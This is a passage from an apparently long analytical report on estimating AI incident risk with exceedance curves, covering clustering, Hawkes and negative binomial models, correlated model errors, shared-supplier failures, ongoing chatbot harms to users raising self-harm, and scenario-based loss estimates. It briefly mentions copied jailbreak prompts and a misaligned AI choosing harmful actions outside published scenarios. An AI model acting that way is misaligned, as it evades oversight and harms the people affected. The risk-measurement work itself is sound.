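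Nagaraj and Lee's more useful point is that a single attack can raise both frequency and severity. It can make an agent more likely to do harm, make the harm harder to detect and extend it to more systems. In their simulation, attackers triggered 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%. The expected loss was 2.1 times the figure they got by multiplying the separate averages of each factor. They chose the inputs for illustration, so these results show that the effect can be large but don't measure its actual size.

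An example shows when the link matters. Suppose a company has one $10,000 incident in each of nine weeks, then 11 incidents of $100,000 in a tenth week, when someone attacks it. It averages two incidents a week. Severity averages $19,000 if every week counts equally, and multiplying that by two incidents gives a loss of $38,000 a week. The actual loss averaged $119,000 a week.

Averaging severity over the 20 incidents instead of the ten weeks gives $59,500, which makes the product correct. The expected loss is therefore right even when frequency and severity are linked, provided both averages come from the same incidents. Trout and colleagues describe insurers multiplying severity, probability and usage with separate evidence for each, which can make the expected loss wrong. Even when both averages come from the same incidents, the spread of the yearly total will be wrong, because the model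 assumes that bad weeks for frequency and bad weeks for severity don't coincide.

### Why bank regulators gave up on internal models

Operational risk is a bank's risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. International rules once let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for this risk, under the Advanced Measurement Approach. That capital had to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. According to Federal Reserve guidance, many banks used the loss distribution approach as a core technique, although they didn't have to.

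The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed abolishing the approach in its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016). It argued that the approach's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made banks hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. The final reforms followed in the Committee's *Basel III* (2017). A summary from the Bank for International Settlements adds two objections to internal models in general: banks have an incentive to produce low figures, and nobody can model some kinds of exposure reliably.

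None of these documents attributes the problem to the Poisson assumption. The choice of severity distribution alone can make a one-in-a-thousand-year figure almost meaningless. The lognormal and the power law fitted earlier to the invented record both match the observed losses well. But at 20 incidents a year, the total that the company would exceed once in a thousand years is about $17 billion under the lognormal and $44 trillion under the power law, so a company free to choose between them would have an incentive to use the lognormal.

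The replacement is a standard formula based on a bank's accounts and past losses. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, found that the formula doesn't respond properly when a bank's risks change. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, banks would keep their models and reuse them for "Pillar 2" capital, which supervisors assess bank by bank on top of the standard minimum.

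AI regulators would face the same incentives and have much less data. A developer can reasonably use a compound Poisson model for its own planning, but a legal requirement shouldn't depend on an extreme figure from a model that the developer chose.

### Testing whether arrivals are Poisson

The dispersion ratio is the variance of the incident counts divided by the variance that a Poisson model predicts. If the rate is constant, the predicted variance equals the mean. The ratio should be close to 1 if the model fits, with a standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)) for n periods. A ratio well above 1 suggests that incidents cluster or that the rate changes, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

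The variance-to-mean ratio can also miss a clear trend. The invented company's yearly totals were 14, 16, 19, 23 and 28, with a variance of 31.5 and a mean of 20, so the ratio is 1.6. With only five years of data, a constant-rate Poisson process would give a ratio at least that high 18% of the time. Yet the count rose every year, and a test for a linear trend gives p = 0.013, so an analyst should also test for a trend. Two other checks are whether the standard deviation of the gaps between incidents is close to their mean, and whether the correlation between one month's count and the next is near zero. Both should hold if incidents follow a Poisson process with a constant rate.

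Abraham and colleagues report dispersion ratios for two kinds of AI incident. For autonomous vehicles, they counted 75 incidents over 128 months by the date each incident happened. The counts had a variance of 0.75 and a mean of 0.62, a ratio of 1.2. A negative binomial model, which allows extra variance, fit the counts hardly any better than a Poisson model.

That result doesn't support a constant rate, because both models included a time trend. The negative binomial fit is the regression mentioned earlier that found a clear rise. By a rough calculation, the trend accounts for a little over a third of the excess variance. The vehicle counts are therefore compatible with a Poisson process whose rate rises, which is a weaker assumption than the compound Poisson model's constant rate.

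For deepfakes, with 296 incidents over 103 months, the ratio was 1.85 and the Poisson model clearly failed. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the one for vehicles, because it comes from a regression that adjusted for the growing availability of deepfake software. The raw counts must vary far more, since they rose from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13 a month in 2025. Abraham and colleagues attribute the excess to the "viral" nature of deepfakes, meaning that one famous case draws worldwide attention. If so, part of the clustering comes from changes in what people notice and report.

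The correction for late reports may also have added some variance. It multiplies recent counts by up to five, and scaling a Poisson count multiplies its dispersion ratio by the same factor. But the correction affects only the last four months, so it probably explains little of the excess variance.

### How much such sparse data can show

The vehicle record is too sparse to rule out clustering. In 57% of the months there were no incidents, and no month had more than four. If a fifth of all incidents came in pairs, two in the same month from the same flaw, the true dispersion ratio would be 1.2, and a test on 128 months at the usual 5% level would miss the clustering about half the time. Abraham and colleagues also considered a model in which one incident makes others more likely, but found too little data to fit it reliably.

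The choice of date matters even more. Elsewhere in the paper, Abraham and colleagues say that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean for both vehicles and deepfakes. These figures contradict the ratio of 1.2 unless they come from counting news reports by publication date, which seems to be the explanation. The 75 vehicle incidents produced 565 reports, or about 7.5 each. If M is the number of reports per incident and all of an incident's reports appear in the same month, the compound Poisson model gives the report counts a variance-to-mean ratio of E[M²]/E[M], which can't be lower than the mean of M. Even independent incidents would then show a ratio of at least 7.5.

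Using the report date instead of the incident date reverses the trend for vehicles, from a rise to a fall. The average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days, so the two dates often fall in different months or years. A test of arrivals should use the incident date.

Editors also influence the ratio when they decide what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database sometimes records closely related events under a single entry, which removes clustering from the data. Allmendinger and colleagues, who merged records from three databases, told their language model to keep records separate when in doubt, because losing an incident to a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a list, but the duplicates it leaves look like clustering in the incident counts.

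All of these tests concern only when incidents happen, so even a perfect dispersion ratio would leave the two assumptions about severity untested. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their deepfake counts give an academic demonstration the same weight as a multi-million-dollar fraud.

In the vehicle study, the monthly incident count had a correlation of 0.47 with the monthly sum of severity weights. If severities were independent of one another and of the count, the correlation should be E[W]/√E[W²], where W is the weight of one incident, or 0.79 with the paper's weights. The lower observed correlation could mean that busy months had milder incidents, but a mismatch in how the two series were dated or corrected seems more likely, given the paper's conflicting dates for the Cruise incident. In either case, the correlation would be weak evidence about injuries or losses, because the weights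 come from the national-security ratings. A proper test needs a measured loss and a reliable date for each incident. The analyst could then check whether losses differ between early and late incidents, and between busy and quiet months.

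## What happens to the curve when incidents cluster, share a cause or change over time?

An exceedance curve stays correct when incidents come in bursts, because it gives the average number of incidents per year, and averages add up whether or not the events are independent. The probabilities and error bars that analysts derive from the curve can be wrong if they assume independence. For example, a company that averages one severe incident a year could have them singly or in bursts of four about once every four years. The curve would be the same in both cases, but the chance of having at least one severe incident in a given year would be lower with bursts.

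| | Singly | In bursts of four |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents per year, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 63% | 22% |
| Chance of four or more in a year | 2% | 22% |
| Chance of none in five years | 0.7% | 29% |
| Dispersion ratio | 1 | 4 |

Incidents that arrive singly and incidents that arrive in bursts can give the same curve and the same expected loss. But applying the Poisson formula to the bursts would overstate the chance of a bad year almost threefold and understate the chance of a very bad one more than tenfold. Five years without a severe incident would be strong evidence of a rate below one a year if incidents arrive singly, but weak evidence if they arrive in bursts. Error bars widen by the square root of the dispersion ratio, which is four here, so they double.

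### Incidents that trigger other incidents

One reason for bursts is imitation. Someone publishes a prompt that gets round a chatbot's safeguards and others copy it, or a fraudster who succeeds with a cloned voice tries the same trick on the next victim. The usual model for this is the Hawkes process, which Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review. Every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks:

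rate at time t = λ₀ + μ(t − T₁) + μ(t − T₂) + …

Here λ₀ is a constant background rate, T₁, T₂ and so on are the times of earlier incidents, and μ describes how much each one adds to the rate and how quickly its effect fades. The area under μ, called the branching ratio η, is the average number of incidents that one incident triggers directly. Those trigger others, so each background incident leads to a cluster with an average size of 1 + η + η² + …, or 1/(1 − η), including itself. The long-run rate is therefore λ₀/(1 − η), and a share η of all incidents were triggered by earlier ones. If η reaches 1, the number of incidents grows without limit.

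The negative binomial distribution also allows for uneven counts, but it assumes that the rate varies randomly from period to period, not that incidents affect one another. If the average count is m, the variance is m + km², where k measures how much the rate varies. Setting k = 0 gives the Poisson model again.

| Pattern, with one severe incident a year on average | Dispersion ratio | At least one in a year | Four or more in a year |
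|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1 | 63% | 2% |
| Hawkes, η = 0.5, with short clusters | 4 | 39% | 8% |
| Negative binomial, k = 3 | 4 | 37% | 9% |
| Bursts of exactly four | 4 | 22% | 22% |

The last three patterns have the same mean and variance but different probabilities, so the analyst needs both the dispersion ratio and the size of the clusters to correct a forecast. The Hawkes and negative binomial rows are nearly identical, so yearly counts are a poor way to tell whether incidents trigger one another or the rate just varies.

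Most of the evidence on clustering comes from cyberattacks. According to *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion*, early work modelled attacks as Poisson processes, and later work used Hawkes processes and epidemic models in which the rate depends on how many systems are infected. *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020) found self-excitation in US data breaches, meaning that one breach raises the risk of others. The model fitted better when this extra risk built up after a delay than when it started at once.

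Some of this apparent contagion may come from a shared cause. Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, fitted a plain Hawkes process to publicly reported attacks from 2021 and estimated η at 0.61. They then let the rate also rise whenever a new software vulnerability appeared in the US government's list, which grew by about 49 a day, and the estimate fell to 0.36. The expected number of attacks was about 7 a day in both models, but by a rough calculation from their parameters, the standard deviation of the yearly total fell from about 130 attacks to 80. This drop matters little for an insurer's premium but affects the reserves it holds against a bad year.

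It is less clear that the vulnerabilities caused the attacks. In the fitted model, the effect of a new vulnerability halves in about nine hours, which seems very little time for attackers to build and use an exploit. Another possible explanation is that both vulnerabilities and reported attacks rise on working days.

A rising incident rate can also look like contagion. Boumezoued and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the number of attacks in one month and the next, in a database whose yearly total doubled from 1,310 in 2018 to 2,649 in 2022. A Poisson process whose rate rose in the same yearly steps would give a correlation of about 0.9 without any contagion.

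*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) reports a similar problem with alerts from software that detects network intrusions. The estimate of self-excitation was much smaller in the full data than in a 1% sample, and a smoothly changing rate described the full data better. The remaining self-excitation appeared mostly over intervals too short to be useful in an annual report. For AI incidents, where the data are much sparser, an analyst should account for any trend before looking for clustering in what is left.

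### Curves by cluster and by incident

The simplest way to handle clustering is to draw two curves, one that counts incidents and one that counts clusters. If each severe incident in the opening example costs $10 million, a burst of four costs $40 million.

| Loss of at least | Incidents per year | Clusters per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 0.25 |
| $40 million | 0 | 0.25 |

The area under both curves is $10 million a year, so the expected loss is the same whichever curve is used. But only the cluster curve shows that the company can lose $40 million at once. The Poisson formula also works again on the cluster curve if the clusters are independent. With F = 0.25, it gives the correct 22% chance of at least one cluster in a year.

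Whether a burst of incidents counts as one event or several also affects how much an insurer pays. If a policy pays at most $15 million per event, a burst of four incidents could cost the insurer $40 million if each counts as a separate event, but only $15 million if they count as one. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider stating in the contract when several losses count as one event.

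The author also has to state the rule for forming clusters. A shared flaw, model version or attacker is a better criterion than dates alone when the record identifies one, because two unrelated incidents can fall in the same week and one flaw can cause incidents for a year. Public records often mix single events with continuous episodes. Allmendinger and colleagues count either as one incident, and they file later lawsuits, fines and recalls under it. By that rule, a month of daily attacks by one group could count as one incident or thirty, depending on whether the editor considers them continuous. An analyst who can't settle such cases should draw the cluster curve under both a strict rule and a loose one.

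Intervals should come from resampling whole clusters. The analyst draws a number from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the number of clusters on record, picks that many clusters from the record, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the curve. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each severity forms the interval. The number of clusters has to vary because otherwise, if every cluster had four incidents, every repetition would give the same total and the interval for that total would have no width.

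With 20 severe incidents in 20 years, the usual Poisson interval for the rate is 0.6 to 1.5 a year. If the incidents came in five bursts of four, resampling gives 0.2 to 2.0, and an exact calculation based on five independent bursts gives 0.3 to 2.3. The last two intervals differ because five bursts are too few for resampling to work well. The severe end of a real curve may contain only one or two bursts, so the exact calculation is safer there.

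### Failures with a shared cause

Incidents can also coincide because the same fault causes all of them, without one triggering another. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They note that human employees also fall for scams, but no single update changes all employees at once. They cite as a precedent the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one company's software disabled computers around the world. They estimate the US losses at tens of billions of dollars.

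*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) models shared causes and contagion separately. It represents a shared cause with a Cox process, in which the incident rate follows a random outside factor, and contagion with a Hawkes process, in which each incident makes others more likely. In both, busy months tend to follow busy months, but the two call for different responses. Quick action after the first incident can stop imitators, whereas a flaw in a shared model will keep causing incidents until the supplier fixes it.

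Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. A company that switches from one leading model to another may therefore avoid fewer of the old model's errors than it expects.

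Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been independent. Part of the gap is legitimate, since some applicants suit a job better than others, but a mistake that many models share could lead every employer to reject the same person.

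Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation of errors directly. It was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They convert a correlation ρ among n systems into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten copies of one model count as about 1.4 independent systems. As the number of systems grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, so the limit would be 1.5 for copies of one model and 2.5 for different models. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to training on human preferences. In one model family with 8 billion parameters, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

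The exact values may not carry over to current systems. Begin and colleagues mostly tested small models, on questions designed around common misconceptions, and they acknowledge that such questions may inflate the correlation. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) raises the more general objection that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other.

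This objection matters less for estimating losses, because an insurer pays all the claims when every model fails at once, even if the cause is that the cases were hard. It does change the remedy, since using several models won't help with a case that all of them get wrong. A bigger gap in the evidence is that these studies compare answers to identical questions. Incidents will coincide to the same extent only if the same trigger reaches many deployments at about the same time, as a faulty update would.

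### Why independent severities understate bad years

Severities can be correlated even if the number of incidents is steady. A company might have exactly ten incidents every year, each with a 10% chance of being severe, for an average of one severe incident a year. If the severities are independent, it will have five or more severe incidents about once in 600 years. If one shared weakness determines the severity of all ten, it will have ten severe incidents about once in ten years and none in the other years. The exceedance curve is the same in both cases, and a test of the yearly incident counts would not detect the difference.

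For n losses that each have variance σ² and a correlation ρ with one another,

variance of the total = nσ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The bracket is the same as in the formula for the effective number. With 20 losses and a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviation of the total is 2.9 times what it would be if the losses were independent. Like any variance formula, this one fails for a power-law tail with α of 2 or less.

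Adding more customers doesn't spread out the risk from a shared cause. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that for fleets of AI agents built on one model, losses in the worst years, relative to fleet size, never fall below a fixed minimum, however large the fleet. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. In the second column, half of that chance comes from a flaw that affects every customer at once.

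| | Independent failures | Half the risk from one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard deviation | $1 million | $7 million |
| Chance of losing $10 million or more in a year | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 200 |
| Standard deviation with 10,000 customers, relative to the expected loss | 0.1 | 7 |

A record of past incidents is unlikely to reveal the shared flaw, since the insurer would expect to wait 200 years for it to appear, so the display has to include a scenario. The analyst names the failure, counts the customers who depend on the faulty component, and estimates what share of them would suffer a loss and how large the loss would be.

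For instance, if 300 of an insurer's customers use the same model and a flaw in it would cost half of them $200,000 each, the total is $30 million. If experts think this could happen between once in 10 years and once in 100 years, the scenario adds between 0.01 and 0.1 a year to the cluster curve at every amount up to $30 million. On the incident curve, it would add 1.5 to 15 losses a year, each of $200,000, which would look like routine small losses. The scenario should have its own line, so that readers can tell the experts' estimate from recorded losses.

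Trout and colleagues want insurers and risk modellers to develop scenarios of this kind for AI. In the meantime, they advise insurers to exclude losses from model suppliers' failures, which they consider uninsurable for now. This exclusion leaves the risk with the insurers' customers.

### Rates and severities that change

A five-year average is a good estimate for next year only if the rate of incidents hasn't changed. If the expected number of severe incidents doubles every year and totals five over five years, the yearly figures are about 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.3 and 2.6, and next year's is 5.2. The chance of four or more severe incidents next year is then 76%, compared with 2% at the five-year average of one a year.

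Five incidents are too few to show that the rate is doubling. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the yearly growth factor would run from about 0.9 to 4.5, so the data would also be compatible with a slight decline. Growth estimated from all incidents, which are more numerous, may not apply to the severe ones. In the invented record of 100 incidents, total incidents grew by about 19% a year, while incidents of $1 million or more stayed at three a year.

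Separate curves for early and late years show where the change happened. Here are the first two and last two years of that record.

| Loss of at least | Years 1 and 2, per year | Years 4 and 5, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 15 | 25.5 |
| $100,000 | 8 | 8 |
| $1 million | 3 | 3 |
| $10 million | 1 | 1 |
| $100 million | 0 | 0.5 |

The curve rose at its left-hand end and stayed level in the middle. The change at $100 million rests on a single incident.

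Wider use of an unchanged system raises the whole curve by the same distance on logarithmic axes, and so does an equal improvement in reporting at every severity. A new capability may extend the right-hand end, and a safeguard against one type of failure may lower only part of the curve. If the tail follows a power law with α = 1, doubling the loss from every incident raises it as much as doubling the number of incidents, so the analyst needs the counts and the individual losses to tell which happened.

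Types of incident that behave differently should also have separate curves. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found in a large commercial database that the effects of time and contagion on the frequency and severity of cyber losses varied by type of risk. A pooled curve could stay the same while one type of incident became much worse and another much better.

Choosing where one period ends and the next begins is difficult. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm that splits a series wherever its average level shifts. It found five breaks in California's mandatory reports of self-driving collisions from 2019 to 2025 and three in the AI Incident Database over the same period, only two of which matched breaks in the collision reports. Breaks in a news-based record like this database may therefore reflect changes in coverage. It is safer to fix the periods in advance,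 by date or by a known event such as the release of a new model, than to pick the split that makes the change look largest.

For deepfakes, the algorithm found a break in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. Abraham and colleagues had adjusted the counts for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, so the earlier date could mean that risk rose before anyone noticed. The earlier date could also come from the adjustment itself, which uses GitHub bookmarks to measure availability.

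A curve drawn from a short period is current but contains few severe incidents, and this trade-off is unusually harsh for AI because the systems change quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold over a one-year insurance policy. Longer tasks don't translate directly into larger losses, but a severity curve from five years ago describes very different systems. An analyst can use a long-run curve to show the tail in more detail and a recent curve to show the current rate, and report the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

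### When severity affects frequency

Severe incidents can change how many incidents follow, and with deliberate attacks they often increase the number. Boumezoued and colleagues cite work by Martin Eling and others that found a strong correlation between the frequency and severity of cyber incidents. Nagaraj and Lee give a reason to expect the same correlation in AI incidents. If the cost of finding a flaw in a model stays the same however many companies use it, but the reward grows with that number, attackers will prefer the most widely used models, where a successful attack does the most damage.

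They also argue that better detection can push attackers towards irreversible harm. Fixing one weakness may lower the curve by less than the past losses from that weakness suggest, because some attackers will try something else. Their argument is theoretical, but it is a good reason to draw separate curves for attacks and accidents.

A severe accident may reduce the number of accidents that follow, because someone withdraws the system. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) halted the company's driverless service on 24 October. Within days, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, after the department accused it of withholding video of the accident (Fortune, 2023).

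Abraham and colleagues found that Cruise's reported collisions in California, previously six to eight a month, dropped to near zero after the suspension. Across the United States, crashes involving automated vehicles fell from 143 in the first quarter of 2023 to 69 in the first quarter of 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The fall doesn't show how safe the cars were per mile, because cars taken off the road can't crash, but on a curve of incidents per year it would look like a great improvement in safety. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly after the suspension, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavier media coverage, though the rise was not statistically significant.

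The feedback began before the October accident. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on 17 August and that the state responded by limiting the number of Cruise cars on the road. One of the five breaks in California's collision reports falls in August 2023. Abraham and colleagues link this break to the later suspension, but the August limit fits its date better.

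IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, notes that a crash involving Cruise and a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test vehicle were enough to shut down driverless programmes. It adds that such crashes may not represent how these vehicles perform in general.

Withdrawals also bias comparisons between companies. Suppose every company's cars have one severe accident per 10 million miles on average, and each company closes after its first severe accident. About 37% of companies would reach 10 million miles without a severe accident, and a curve based only on the companies still operating would show none. The remedy is to keep closed companies' accidents and miles in the data and to mark each withdrawal date on any curve by period.

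This kind of feedback requires someone who can withdraw the system. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, which a few identifiable companies operate under permits, with deepfake software, which anonymous users have copied thousands of times. They report that deepfake risk fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. However, only about one deepfake incident was recorded every five months at the time, so this is weak evidence of what a platform can achieve.

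## What can be shown when harm accumulates, or has not happened yet?

An exceedance curve needs a list of separate past events. Some AI harm builds up over millions of conversations, with no clear beginning or end, and the disasters people fear most have never happened. An analyst can still draw something useful in both cases, but the result depends heavily on how they define an event and whose judgement they trust.

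### One event or thousands

Suppose a fault in a bookkeeping assistant costs 1,000 small businesses $1,000 each in one year. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether harm spread over many deployments of one model is one incident or many. An analyst could log one incident for each business, one for each of the ten resellers that sold the assistant, or one for the fault as a whole.

| Loss of at least | One per business | One per reseller | One for the fault |
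|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 a year | 10 a year | 1 a year |
| $10,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| $100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| $1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | $1 million a year | $1 million a year | $1 million a year |

Merging the losses lowers the left-hand end of the curve and extends the curve to the right. The total harm stays the same, but merging the losses can determine whether anyone notices it. If the record includes only losses of $10,000 or more, it omits the 1,000 small losses when they are counted separately, and so misses $1 million of harm.

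The choice of how to group these losses can also decide whether the company meets a limit. Frequency times severity is $1 million under every grouping, so a criterion line with a slope of −1 gives the same result in all three columns. With a slope of −2, the merged incident looks 1,000 times worse against the limit than the separate losses do, which gives the company a reason to report them separately.

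Existing databases do not follow one rule for dividing related harms into entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the large number of sexualised images from Grok, but four for a Russian influence operation that Gomez and colleagues treat as a single cluster.

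The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, already requires firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues tested a procedure that does the same for AI incidents within a set time window. California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining related ones.

We would count harm as one incident if one repair would have prevented all of it. The bookkeeping fault is then one incident with 1,000 losses. If the fault returns after the repair, that is a second incident. "Chatbots invent facts" is not an incident, because no single repair would stop it. The record should still list the 1,000 losses separately, since a business deciding whether to buy the assistant needs to know its chance of losing $1,000.

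### Harm with no beginning or end

The repair rule doesn't help when harm continues at a low level and nobody can identify a fault whose repair would end it. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for an ongoing harm that affects a large population and is mild in most cases. It differs from a hazard because the harm is already happening. Their main example is psychological harm among chatbot users. They cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

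They argue that reporting rules built around events miss such harm because no single conversation is severe enough to report. Grouping the conversations creates a different problem, because their own procedure includes a check for whether an incident has spread across borders, and the answer is always yes for a harm that is present everywhere all the time. A regulator can either accept a constant alert or turn it off and stop tracking the harm.

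An exceedance curve has a similar difficulty, because the analyst has to choose where to divide the harm into events. A plot over time avoids this. Mengesha and colleagues published yearly totals of bad chatbot responses to US users who raised suicide or self-harm, but their inputs also allow a rough weekly estimate. We interpolated the July 2025 column.

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
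|---|---|---|---|
| US weekly chatbot users | 34 million | 165 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week | 51,000 | 250,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Bad responses per week | 31,000 | 150,000 | 29,000 |

The yearly total rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but by the end of 2025 the weekly number was slightly below its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two periods hides such a spike and reversal. The size of the fall is doubtful because the estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots.

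On an exceedance curve, the severity of the incident would depend on how the analyst divided the record. The same data would give an incident of 150,000 bad responses if divided by week in July, or one of 4 million if divided by year. A plot of cumulative harm doesn't require dividing the record, but it can never fall. It would reach 6.4 million at the end of 2025, and the improvement would appear only as a flatter slope.

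The plot over time gives every bad response the same weight, so it doesn't show severity. To show it, an analyst could draw an exceedance curve that counts people instead of incidents. For each amount of harm, such as days in hospital, the curve would show how many users suffered at least that much in a given quarter. Drawing it requires data that follows users over time, which public incident databases cannot provide.

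Prevalence, the number of people affected at any one time, is also different from the number of new cases. If 500,000 people are affected in an average week, there are 26 million episodes a year if each lasts a week, but only 500,000 if each lasts a year. Nobody can turn the OpenAI figure into a yearly rate without knowing how long episodes last. The figure also doesn't show how much of the harm chatbots caused, because some of these people would have been ill anyway.

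### Monitoring against a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose that companies report an abnormal change in a standing condition instead of its mere presence. Financial firms already do something similar with fraud, comparing losses with a baseline and raising an alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. The proposal has three steps:

1. Regulators and companies agree on categories of harm. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", so nobody can add or compare the two figures.
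2. Companies measure each category continuously. Their disclosures so far have been one-off research results.
3. Regulators set the tolerances. A company would have to report a sudden spike, a sustained rise over a set period, or a level above a fixed threshold.

Mengesha and colleagues quote OpenAI as finding explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of weekly users. Gomez and colleagues give 0.07% for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts together. A combined figure should not be lower than the figure for one of its parts, so the 0.07% probably leaves suicidal thoughts out. The two papers seem to define the category differently, even though both describe the same company's disclosures.

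Measurement error is a serious problem at such low rates. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 70% of the 0.07%. A software update that raised the error rate to one in 1,250 would look like a 43% rise in illness. Companies would need to run the old and new versions side by side before reporting a change.

A baseline can also make a large harm seem normal. If the baseline is 500,000 affected people a week, a steady 500,000 never triggers a report. The Bank of England's rules avoid this by requiring each financial firm to define the point at which disruption becomes intolerable, however common it is. The fixed threshold in the third step could do the same for AI. We think it is essential, because without it the companies with the worst baselines could cause the most harm before having to report it.

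Gomez and colleagues have not tested tolerance monitoring. They note that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection, probably across several companies, and that without common rules, each developer will set its own.

### Building a curve from scenarios

A few years without a disaster are weak evidence about how likely one is. After five such years, we can't tell whether the annual chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000, so any estimate that small must rest on other evidence.

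Carpenter and colleagues want to get it from written scenarios. Their model is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance, which describes a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, down to the wind direction. Insurers then estimate what they would have to pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The proposed procedure for AI works in rounds:

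1. An agency writes a detailed narrative of one disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the result with the narrative, and starts on another disaster.

The estimates lead directly to an exceedance curve. If scenario k has a yearly rate λₖ and a loss Zₖ, then

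F(s) = λ₁ × P(Z₁ ≥ s) + λ₂ × P(Z₂ ≥ s) + …

Here is an invented example with three scenarios, each with a single loss figure.

| Loss | Rate of this scenario | F(s), this loss or more | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 50 | 2.55% | $20 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 200 | 0.55% | $50 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 0.05% | $50 million |

The sum is correct only if the scenarios don't overlap. If the agency wrote ten versions of the $10 billion disaster and the underwriters gave each one the probability of the whole group, that part of the curve would be ten times too high. The curve will be far too low if each scenario covers only one specific event, such as a bomb at a particular street corner, which is extremely unlikely, rather than a whole class of similar attacks.

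So far, the case for the procedure is mathematical. Carpenter and colleagues show that an analyst who ignores scenarios underestimates the total risk, but they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. They concede that without a real catastrophe there is "no reality check". If the underwriters put a risk at ten times its true value, an analyst who left it out would be closer to the truth.

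They address the worry about alarmist estimates by separating the writers from the underwriters, so that a vivid story can still receive a very low probability. This should help, though an underwriter who isn't selling a policy loses nothing by being wrong. They note that even with this separation, writers may favour dramatic disasters or ones that resemble past events, and there will be some disasters that nobody thinks of. A misaligned AI system might also avoid the published scenarios and choose harmful actions that people hadn't imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

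### Borrowing a distribution

Another approach starts with data from a similar activity. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, takes a distribution fitted to the process that AI is replacing and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure with a heavy tail:

P(S ≥ s) = (1 − ε) × P(borrowed loss ≥ s) + ε × P(extreme loss ≥ s)

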